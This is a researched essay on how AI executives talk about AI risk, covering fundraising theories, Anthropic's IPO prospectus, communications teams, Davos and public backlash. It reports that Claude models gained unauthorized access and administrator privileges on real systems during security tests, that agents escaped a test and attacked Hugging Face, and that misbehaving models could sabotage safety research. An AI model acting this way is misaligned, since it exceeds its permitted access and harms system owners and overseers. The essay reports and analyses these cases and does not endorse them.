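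The weak step in this argument is the claim that danger will limit the number of competitors. A government that believes a product could kill everyone might ban it instead of letting four firms sell it. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios they were nervous about a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. So a warning helps with fundraising only if it is alarming enough to keep competitors out but not so alarming that it leads to a ban.

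The February fundraising doesn't show that the warnings worked either. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter, a quarter Mowshowitz thinks was disappointing. Investors would want a share of a company growing that fast whatever its chief executive said about extinction.

If executives gave warnings mainly to raise money, those who needed money most should have warned most. Zuckerberg fits this pattern, because Meta can pay for much of its AI from advertising and he speaks optimistically about the technology. But Hassabis signed the extinction statement even though Google also has a huge advertising business, and OpenAI's founders were writing about harm in 2015, when they ran a nonprofit with no shares to sell.

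Some executives use the danger to make a different sales argument. Alex Karp runs Palantir, a publicly traded data-analysis company that sells to the military. He told CNBC that AI would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated voters, many of them women and Democrats. He added that without AI's military uses, it would be very hard to explain to Americans why they should accept such disruption. An investor can take this as a reason to expect the government to keep buying.

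Steve Dowling, the podcast host who called executives' predictions "part fundraising", also attributed them to a desire to justify their companies' existence and engage an audience, and probably a little ego. A mix of motives seems more realistic than a single one, but it is hard to test because almost any statement would fit at least one of them. Paul Keary, chief executive of the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives say their warnings reflect genuine concern. Sincere warnings can still help raise money, so the fundraising explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying.

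Altman has used the theory against a competitor. After Anthropic unveiled a model and gave it to only a few partners, Amodei again warned of a "serious employment crisis", and Axios reports that Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Altman competes with Anthropic for investors and has given many warnings himself, so his opinion is weak evidence about Amodei's motives, but it does show that people in the industry find the explanation believable.

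### "Delighted to be wrong"

By May 2026 both companies were preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, and both chief executives had begun to sound calmer about AI's effect on jobs. The Decoder linked the two in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, writing that the change came "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs".

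Amodei's new argument was about demand. Sitting beside the head of JPMorgan Chase on May 5, he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. As Lichtenberg explains it, if AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal advice gets cheaper, more people buy it, and the country may need more lawyers. Amodei immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption". Lichtenberg thinks this caveat undermines the reassuring version of the argument, because new demand takes time to appear and a worker who loses a job this year can't wait for it.

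Altman changed his forecast more plainly. He had warned that entire categories of jobs could vanish. A year later, in late May, he told Matt Comyn, the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he was "delighted to be wrong." He also said that he and his executives had been right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its effect on office work.

Perhaps they had looked at the data. The Yale Budget Lab had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI. Axios cites Stanford researchers who found that unemployment had risen since 2023 mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI. On the job site Indeed, openings for software engineers were up more than 18 percent in a year, while openings overall fell 4.3 percent. Technology companies were laying people off, including nearly 8,000 at Meta, and several blamed AI. But Sophia Velastegui, Microsoft's former chief AI officer,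 said layoffs help pay for AI and that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any layoff.

The data explain Altman's change of view better than Amodei's. Altman had expected more damage "by now", so a lack of damage was direct evidence against his prediction. Amodei's forecast covered one to five years, and only one had passed. He also supported his new view with an economic theory that was already available to him when he made that forecast.

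If the listings explain the calmer talk, it should have lasted until the companies had sold their shares. It didn't, at least at Anthropic.

| 2026 | What executives said | Progress toward a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | Amodei says automation can expand demand for work | Both companies are preparing |
| Late May | Altman is "delighted to be wrong"; Olah warns of job losses "at very large scale" | Both companies are preparing |
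| June | Amodei again argues that lasting job loss may be intrinsic to AI | Both companies file confidential drafts |
| September | Altman and Amodei warn the United Nations about losing control of AI | Anthropic is weeks from publishing its prospectus |
| October and November | Anthropic tells investors about risks to humanity | Anthropic publishes its prospectus and lists its shares |

Chris Olah's warning at the Vatican is especially hard to reconcile with the theory. He gave it in the same week as Altman's interview, and Anthropic filed its draft on June 1. A company that was softening its message for investors would be very unlikely to send a co-founder to say the opposite just before it filed.

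The speakers' audiences may explain their tone better than the timing of the listings does. Amodei and Altman made their calmest remarks among bankers, and banks are the sort of customer both companies want. Olah was at a conference on AI ethics, where he wasn't addressing customers. Lichtenberg suggests that talk of a bloodbath had also become politically damaging for Amodei, who was suing the Pentagon and facing new regulation. Axios also mentions a surge of hostility from consumers. The listings probably gave both men another reason to reassure people, but their timing doesn't show that they were the main reason.

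Some investors also delivered the reassuring message themselves. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, told Axios that he didn't believe all the jobs would disappear and that people who build AI are so close to it that they "lose perspective". Pincus has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so his financial stake may affect his own perspective.

### What a company must tell investors

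To sell shares to the American public, a company has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. Its main part, the prospectus, must disclose material risks, roughly those a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to buy.

If a company's prospectus contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission, buyers who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors, the executives who sign and the banks selling the shares may also have to pay unless they can show they took reasonable care. An executive who makes a careless prediction in an interview rarely faces this kind of liability.

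The SEC does not vouch for what the company writes. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Readers can still put some faith in the document because the people who wrote it could lose money over what it says.

The law also restricts what a company may say to attract interest before it sells shares. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft on June 1 in a few dry sentences. It gave no price or number of shares and said the announcement was not an offer to sell.

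Despite these restrictions, Amodei published his September essay, in which he warned of a swarm of agents taking over the internet, between the confidential draft and the public prospectus. The rules are about promoting shares, and his warning doesn't look much like promotion, though it is closer than it looks if the fundraising explanation is right.

Liability discourages exaggerated promises more than exaggerated warnings. Shareholders sue over good news that turned out to be false, or bad news that the company hid. They have little reason to sue when a disaster described in the prospectus never happens, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. A company that had spent years overstating the danger of AI could repeat the overstatement in its prospectus with little legal risk.

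Anthropic would have found it harder to leave the danger out of its prospectus, because its own staff were talking about it. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave as intended, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger also said the risk from current models was low. The company responded by pointing to its safety tests and its scaling policy. But if the prospectus had never mentioned extinction, a disappointed shareholder's lawyer could have quoted the staff's warnings in court.

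Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* imagines how lawyers might disclose catastrophic risk to investors, with a mock risk factor that offers "no guarantee" that the company's products won't bring about the collapse of civilization. The State of AI, a small website, predicted that lawyers would instead describe catastrophic risk in terms of ordinary business risks such as regulation, a damaged reputation and lawsuits.

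### Anthropic's prospectus and its public warnings

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, and 93 of its 335 pages cover risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in history.

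The length of Anthropic's section is less impressive than it sounds. Meta is a weak comparison because it went public in 2012, when it was a social network called Facebook. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words, presumably few of them about the end of the world. Much of Anthropic's section also covers familiar business risks, such as losing staff and paying for computers it may not need.

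The filing's warnings about humanity are more unusual. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern. The company also warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

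The State of AI's prediction was half right. Anthropic did name the danger to humanity, but it also described much of the risk in business terms. For example, it says in the filing that its models could develop too quickly for its safety measures, then lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention, and harm to its reputation and business.

Amodei is blunter in public, where he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

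Mills and Mowshowitz disagree less than it seems. Anthropic's prospectus is extraordinary compared with other companies' filings, but rather tame compared with what its leaders say elsewhere. A reader who knew Amodei only from the prospectus would probably think he was less worried than he says he is.

On some subjects, the prospectus is more useful than the speeches because it is more specific. It discloses that four Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

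Securities law encourages this kind of detail. Some American courts have found it misleading for a company to describe something that has already happened as only a risk. A chief executive can tell an audience that AI might break into computer systems, but a prospectus with only that warning, after four models had already done it, would expose the company to a lawsuit. Anyone worried about these models learns more from details such as the password than from another estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

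The filing also shows a tension in Anthropic's position, because the company promotes to investors a process that it warns them about elsewhere in the document. According to Mowshowitz, the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its competitors if it fails to do this. Anthropic also warns that models already write a large and growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. If those models misbehaved, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into their successors.

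Anthropic went further in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10. The company said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. An investor could read this alarming statement as a forecast of growth, and it has more legal weight than an essay.

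Amodei had also publicly called for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators regardless of what other companies do, but will take the other steps in Amodei's plan only if the whole industry does. This is consistent with the version of its scaling policy that Anthropic adopted in February. People who heard only a headline about pacing the frontier may have expected Anthropic to commit to more.

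The two kinds of document also have different purposes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei aims to map the dangers and begin "a battle plan to defeat them" while avoiding what he calls doomerism, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. The prospectus helps people decide whether to buy shares. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus, written for the public. Such a document would improve on manifestos if people could sue over it.

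### Did the risks put investors off?

Investors seem to have worried more about public hostility than about extinction. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic's prospectus would list the backlash as a key risk. In early November, potential buyers doubted whether Anthropic could list that month, according to four people familiar with investors' discussions cited in Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026). KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* notes that every other technology company on the autumn IPO calendar had already dropped out.

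Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the 93 pages of risks it listed. The sale raised a record amount, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the price rose on the first day.

An investor who cares only about money should ignore the risk of extinction when deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares, even if they believe there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. If it does, the shares will be worthless, but so will the investor's house and savings account, so refusing to buy the shares offers no protection. The investor should instead ask how the company will do if humanity survives. Regulation, lawsuits and angry voters do matter to this investor, because they could ruin Anthropic and leave the investor's other holdings untouched.

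If investors reason this way, they will push a company to address its unpopularity but won't much mind what it says about extinction, unless that talk makes it unpopular. The pressure may grow now that Anthropic has to report its results every quarter. Before the listing, Axios suggested that AI companies might regret neglecting consumers once they had public shareholders to satisfy.

Anthropic's shareholders can't simply vote in a chief executive who sounds more optimistic. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board, and a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other questions. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors can still sell their shares, or refuse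 to buy more if Anthropic needs money for computers, as it probably will given the size of its commitments.

No one outside OpenAI and its advisers can yet make the same comparison for OpenAI. The company said on June 8 that it had filed a confidential draft for its IPO (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It was valued at $852 billion at the time (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). By mid-November it had postponed its listing, probably until 2027 (Barmann, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, 2026). A company that files confidentially must publish its documents at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors, so OpenAI's lawyers still have time to decide how to describe the civilizational risks of AI.

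## How do leaders, communications staff and conferences shape the message?

Many of the best-known claims about AI's future come directly from the people who run the companies. Amodei and Zuckerberg publish long essays under their own names, and Altman gives frequent interviews. Chief executives can speak more freely in an interview than in a prospectus, which lawyers review line by line. Outsiders rarely know how much staff contribute to what these leaders say and publish.

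Some people who considered running communications at OpenAI told the company's representatives that the job was inherently difficult because Altman and other executives have "a long leash in speaking publicly", according to The Information. They also thought Altman seemed to set his own agenda. These remarks are secondhand and come from unnamed candidates, who may have had other reasons for hesitating.

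The best documented example of a chief executive and a communications team sending different messages dates from 2024. Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* reports that Wong's team had grown from eight people when ChatGPT launched to more than 50 by that August. Lindsey Held, who ran public relations, said AI was "less futuristic and scary if you understand the tangible value". Within a couple of months, chief executive Sam Altman had published "The Intelligence Age", a very futuristic essay. The team may have helped with the essay, and a company can want both kinds of message, but hiring people to explain tangible value did not stop the grand promises.

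Anthropic built an even larger team. Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists*, reports that its communications staff tripled over several years to about 80 people, and that it was offering up to $400,000 a year for a head of product communications. The average American communications director earns about $107,000. As the job title suggests, much of this work concerns products. Staff who answer reporters' questions about Claude may have no say in whether Amodei predicts mass unemployment.

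### Ten months without a communications chief

Wong left OpenAI in January 2026, or in December according to The Information. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work and once handled crises for the Clinton White House, led the communications team in the interim. In the spring, OpenAI offered the top communications job to Jill Hazelbaker, a senior executive at Uber, but she turned it down. In September, the company said it would wait until it found the right person.

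OpenAI organized its messages to investors more quickly. In *OpenAI’s search for a chief communications officer hits 9 months*, Forlini (2026) reports that in July the company hired Josh King to oversee financial communications under its finance chief, and retained the public relations firm Brunswick Group to help him prepare for a stock market listing. For several months, OpenAI therefore had a senior specialist to communicate with shareholders, while a stand-in handled communications with everyone else. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cared more about investors than about the public, since it had already tried to fill the chief communications post.

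OpenAI was also unsure how senior the job should be. The communications chief could report to Greg Brockman, the company's president, or to the chief marketing officer, a post vacant since April. The choice affects whether the communications chief hears about a decision early enough to object to it. Bill Margaritis, who led communications at FedEx for 15 years, described the role to Umoh as an "early warning system for the enterprise" in *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge*.

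On November 3, OpenAI announced that Hazelbaker had accepted after all. She was due to start in early December as chief corporate affairs officer, reporting to Brockman (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*). Her job is broader than Wong's. *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (Constantin, 2026) lists reputation, the corporate brand, partnerships and building public trust among her duties. But Wong reported directly to Altman, so Hazelbaker will be one step further from him, and his remarks cause the most trouble. In her first statement, she called AI "the most profound technological shift of our lifetime", which is not the plain talk that Wong had urged on technology executives in August 2026, months after leaving OpenAI.

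It is hard to say how much the vacancy hurt OpenAI. During those months it dealt with the Pentagon contract, a court fight with Elon Musk, the attack on Hugging Face and a lawsuit from Apple. A communications chief might have handled the Pentagon announcement better, but couldn't have stopped a swarm of agents from breaking out of a test. Paul Argenti, the Dartmouth professor, told Forlini that OpenAI could certainly operate without a communications chief, but he thought the danger was that constant controversy would lead investors to see the company as riskier and pay less for its shares.

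Altman has put some of the blame on communication. He said the industry had done a "terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits to ordinary people, and that if the public misunderstands OpenAI's approach to safety, "we've done a bad job of communicating". He is probably partly right, but this explanation also suits a chief executive because it implies that people would approve of the company if they understood it. A family that opposes a nearby data center because of its electricity bill may understand the project well.

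### How AI looks from inside the companies

Steve Dowling, who attributed executives' predictions partly to fundraising, ran communications at Apple and later at OpenAI, and now advises technology startups. In the newsletter interview *Former Apple, OpenAI Comms Head on AI, going direct*, he also argues that people who build AI are so immersed in it that they can lose sight of how it looks to everyone else. He says that what astonishes most people is "old hat to them", so they skip the present and describe apocalyptic futures. He calls this habit "doom trolling", a phrase he took from an article by the writer Cal Newport.

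Dowling thinks this leaves the public behind, and that presenting AI as inevitable makes this worse. "It makes it seem like we don't have a choice," he says. He advises executives to stop extrapolating and meet people where they are.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic published in October 2026, gives some idea of how differently insiders and the public see AI. In August, 1,334 Anthropic employees from every department answered an internal poll, and Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives further details of the method.

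| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| With AI, a work task takes a quarter of the time or less (adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 (adults with jobs) | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 (adults with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
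| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the last row by entering each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. Nobody had to guess a growth rate.

The gap on Nobel-level discoveries may be even wider than it looks. Between 12 and 21 percent of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. If that many were unsure about the Nobel question, only 31 to 34 percent of all the adults polled said yes. The staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know". But the public's figure rose from 39 to 44 percent when Morning Consult asked again in September, so outsiders may be moving toward the insiders' view.

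Anthropic's employees have reasons to expect more from AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Someone who works like this every day could easily come to think that a forecast of mass automation describes their own workplace. But people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and employees who own shares have a financial reason for optimism.

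The survey supports only part of Dowling's account. Insiders and outsiders largely agreed about what AI could already do. We would expect more disagreement if the public were amazed by things the staff had stopped noticing. They disagreed mainly about what comes next. Executives who talk about current abilities therefore start from something the audience already accepts, but if they take a Nobel-level discovery for granted, they assume something most of the audience doubts.

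In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This makes it hard to impress the public without frightening it. If a speech persuades accountants that AI will soon do most of their job, they may well conclude that unemployment will rise, whatever the speaker says about new opportunities.

Still, the survey covers employees in general, not the few executives who give interviews. It makes Dowling's explanation more plausible but doesn't show that executives say alarming things because they have lost touch. They might know how a prediction will sound and make it anyway, because they think it is true or because it attracts attention.

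### Going around the press

Essays, podcasts and social media let a company speak to the public without a reporter in between. Dowling doesn't object to this, but he compares it with CliffsNotes, study guides meant to supplement a book that students sometimes read instead. He says companies that bypass reporters gain distribution but should not "mistake that for instant credibility". Readers of Zuckerberg's manifesto learn what he thinks, but a reporter who has checked the claims and called the critics can give them some reason to believe it.

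He is also skeptical of companies that attack unfavorable coverage, because they rarely succeed. "We need the press more than they need us," he says.

Dowling spent his career dealing with reporters, and the interview appeared in the newsletter of JSA+Partners, a public relations firm that gets its clients into the news. Both have an interest in presenting press coverage as irreplaceable. According to the newsletter, though, only 28 percent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 2025, down from 40 percent five years earlier, so a newspaper's approval can't add much credibility for many readers. Even so, most people who encountered the AI leaders' essays of 2026 probably did so through an article about them that someone else had framed.

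### A week in Davos

Every January the World Economic Forum brings politicians, business leaders and many reporters to Davos, Switzerland. In 2026 the leading AI companies spent part of the week attacking one another. Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, by the journalist Alex Heath, describes how this developed.

On Tuesday, Heath asked Hassabis about OpenAI's decision to test advertisements in ChatGPT. "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue," Hassabis replied. On Wednesday, Amodei said Anthropic didn't need to make money from a billion free users in "some death race with some other large player". On Thursday, Lehane told Heath that Amodei's comments were "elitist" and "undemocratic", and pointed out that Hassabis works for the biggest online advertising platform in the world. Heath admits he helped start the exchange.

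The influence of the setting, Davos, is unusually well documented here. None of the three men had to publish anything. A reporter asked a pointed question, and the rivals were close enough to answer within a day or two. Lehane compared Davos to Manchester, New Hampshire, before a presidential primary, with every campaign in one place, competing for attention.

Dramatic statements did well in that competition. Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) opened with the comparison. Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026) also quoted it, along with Amodei's "nightmare" scenario in which 10 million people, most of them in Silicon Valley, break away from the rest of society and see economic growth of up to 50 percent. It added, "These aren't sci-fi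 writers." Hassabis's more measured remark, that the path to human-like AI was becoming clearer but some ingredients were missing, got a single sentence. Heath called Musk's closing talk boring because Musk had kept it tame.

Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons makes more sense in Davos than in a headline. He was arguing against a particular decision on chip exports, and many of the people there make such decisions. An official could take the comparison as advice about China, but someone who saw only the headline might mostly learn that the head of an AI company compares the chips it depends on to nuclear weapons.

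Lehane thinks the purpose is to get attention. He told Heath that a competitor "trying to move up from the second tier" says provocative things because this "creates a feedback loop", but that the benefit is often short-lived, since people eventually ask what the speaker is doing about the problem. Lehane was talking about a rival, so he had an incentive to describe Amodei's warnings as a tactic. Amodei also told people in Davos that he was about to publish an essay on the bad things AI could bring, so he would presumably have issued the warning without any conference. The coverage shows which statements reporters favor, but it doesn't show that executives choose their statements for that reason.

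Two weeks after the conference, Anthropic continued the argument about advertisements with its first Super Bowl commercial, which presented Claude as the ad-free alternative to ChatGPT. The commercial repeated Amodei's criticism but made a concrete claim that any user could check.

### Graduates who booed

At several American graduation ceremonies in May 2026, graduates interrupted speakers with stadium-wide boos when the speeches turned to AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026). A crowd of about 10,000 at the University of Arizona repeatedly jeered Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who told them that AI "will touch every profession, every classroom, every hospital."

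Eric Schmidt was booed over his remarks about AI in a commencement speech, at least the third such incident in two weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026). The students sat through his brief history of personal computers, but the mood changed when he began to explain how they could use AI agents.

Schmidt was encouraging the graduates, but he presented AI as something that would reach everyone whether they liked it or not. Dowling says this kind of tone takes away people's sense of choice. The graduates had come to collect their degrees rather than to hear about technology, and they had more at stake than the delegates in Davos. Many were about to look for the entry-level jobs that Amodei had said AI could eliminate.

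The boos are limited evidence of what graduates think about AI. eWEEK's *Eric Schmidt Booed as AI Backlash Hits Graduation Stage* (2026) cautions that the reaction to Schmidt was not just about AI. A small part of a crowd can also make a stadium sound hostile, and nobody counted the graduates who stayed quiet. But the incidents fit Gallup's finding that trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen sharply among adults under 30.

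About a week after Schmidt's speech, Altman softened his forecast about jobs, though nothing on record shows that he was responding to the students.

### Who may talk about the danger?

In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Authorities found a document in which he warned that AI would drive humanity extinct. Around the same time, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis-area politician who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "no data centers".

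Lehane responded by asking people to be careful about what they say about AI. "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible," he said, adding that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Lehane criticized both "doomers" and people who promise a life of painting watercolors at the beach. He wanted companies to explain how AI would benefit people and their families.

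The attacks don't clearly support his argument about rhetoric. The man accused of attacking Altman's home was evidently afraid of extinction, but he could have picked up that fear from many people besides AI executives. The shooting in Indiana was about a data center, not extinction. OpenAI's policy chief is also in an awkward position to call for restraint, because Altman himself has warned of disaster for years.

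Lehane's appeal also did not settle what OpenAI would say. Five months later, Altman was warning the United Nations about losing control of AI. The attack on Hugging Face had happened in the meantime, so the two men may have agreed that the situation had changed. But if Lehane had hoped for a lasting change of tone, he didn't get one from his chief executive, even while running the communications team.

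Lower-ranking employees have had less freedom. In December 2025, Wired reported in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Four unnamed people told the magazine that this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

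OpenAI said it had broadened the team's work, not restricted it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid difficult subjects, but that a business putting AI into the world also had to take responsibility for the results and build solutions. Both accounts could be true, since managers may sincerely want research that leads to solutions, and economists may find it harder than before to publish papers that only describe a problem. A finished study that OpenAI had refused to release would be much stronger evidence than either side's description of the atmosphere.

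Anthropic's economists face the same conflict of interest, since their employer's reputation depends partly on their results. They have at least published some unflattering ones. Wilmers and colleagues found that as AI agents spread through Anthropic, the company devoted a smaller share of its hiring to junior technical positions, which is close to what Amodei had warned other employers would do.

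The most serious dispute began on October 9, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three deny this and say OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI maintains the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

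Dismissed employees have reason to describe their conduct favorably, and so does an employer that may have to defend its decision. Companies also have legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them for good reasons. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without seeing the messages to METR and the rules OpenAI says they broke.

The dismissals could affect what the public learns about AI even if OpenAI's account is correct. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's way of talking about the matter had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Altman has called for independent testing of the most powerful models, and outside testers depend on employees to tell them where to look. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow, and have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, will probably tell them less.

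## Are the warnings sincere, and does it matter for trust?

When AI researchers warn about the dangers of their work, people often suspect them of helping to sell it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Critics had said for years that such warnings were either marketing or a way to steer regulation.

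### The case that it is marketing

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to look as if they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a threat of extinction. A customer may conclude that a system capable of causing extinction can certainly handle routine tasks such as answering email.

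Altman made a similar complaint about Anthropic's "fear-based marketing". Anthropic had let only selected organizations use Mythos, and Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman compared its handling of the model to threatening people with a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The price in his comparison was a little unfair, since Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic was giving its partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, $100 million in credits to find and fix weaknesses with Mythos. But companies often give away credits to win customers, so the credits don't prove Altman wrong.

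Andrew Ng, a computer scientist whose company DeepLearning.AI teaches people to use AI, thinks such talk has hurt the whole field. In *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, he accuses leading AI companies of comparing their technology to nuclear weapons to make it seem extraordinarily powerful. He cites a survey by the publicity firm Edelman in which 49 percent of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17 percent embraced it. In China, 10 percent rejected it and 54 percent embraced it. The survey doesn't show that the warnings made Americans wary, and Pew's measure of concern stayed almost flat for three years while the warnings continued.

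*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that grand promises and catastrophic warnings sustain investment in much the same way. Hype about an ordinary gadget fades once people try the gadget, but nobody can check a prediction that AI will save or destroy civilization at some undefined time, so it can hold investors' attention for years. Such predictions also let executives present themselves as ethical guardians of the future. The paper analyzes what AI leaders said, not how anyone responded, and its theory fits the warnings of 2026 less well than earlier ones. Amodei's prediction about agents taking over the internet had a time frame of six to twelve months, and OpenAI's agents had already escaped from a test when he made it.

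### The case that it is lobbying

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a political version of the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to ask for more research, a way of delaying regulation that other industries later copied. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have found a new way to delay regulation, by drawing attention to much larger harms that might come later rather than disputing the evidence of present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

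Present harms then look small, and the companies can argue that only they know how to control what they have made. Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and then didn't observe one. Musk founded an AI company that year. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

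This order of events doesn't show that the extinction statement weakened the law. France and Germany also wanted lighter rules, to protect their own AI companies. And the Act that passed in 2024 gave makers of the most powerful general-purpose models duties that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Those added duties are some evidence against the view that the statement was a scheme to escape regulation.

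Other critics think the companies want regulation, as long as it applies to someone else. Ng suspects some people of spreading fear so that governments will pass laws against competing products, such as open-source models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei vehemently denied this on a July 2025 podcast (Fortune, 2025).

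### What counts against both charges

The fear that AI could escape human control is older than the companies now warning about it. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and that it would be humanity's last necessary invention only if it were docile enough to stay under control. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post, written before OpenAI existed, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the story one that the AI industry imposed. He is right that the industry has spread it most widely, but the industry did not originate it.

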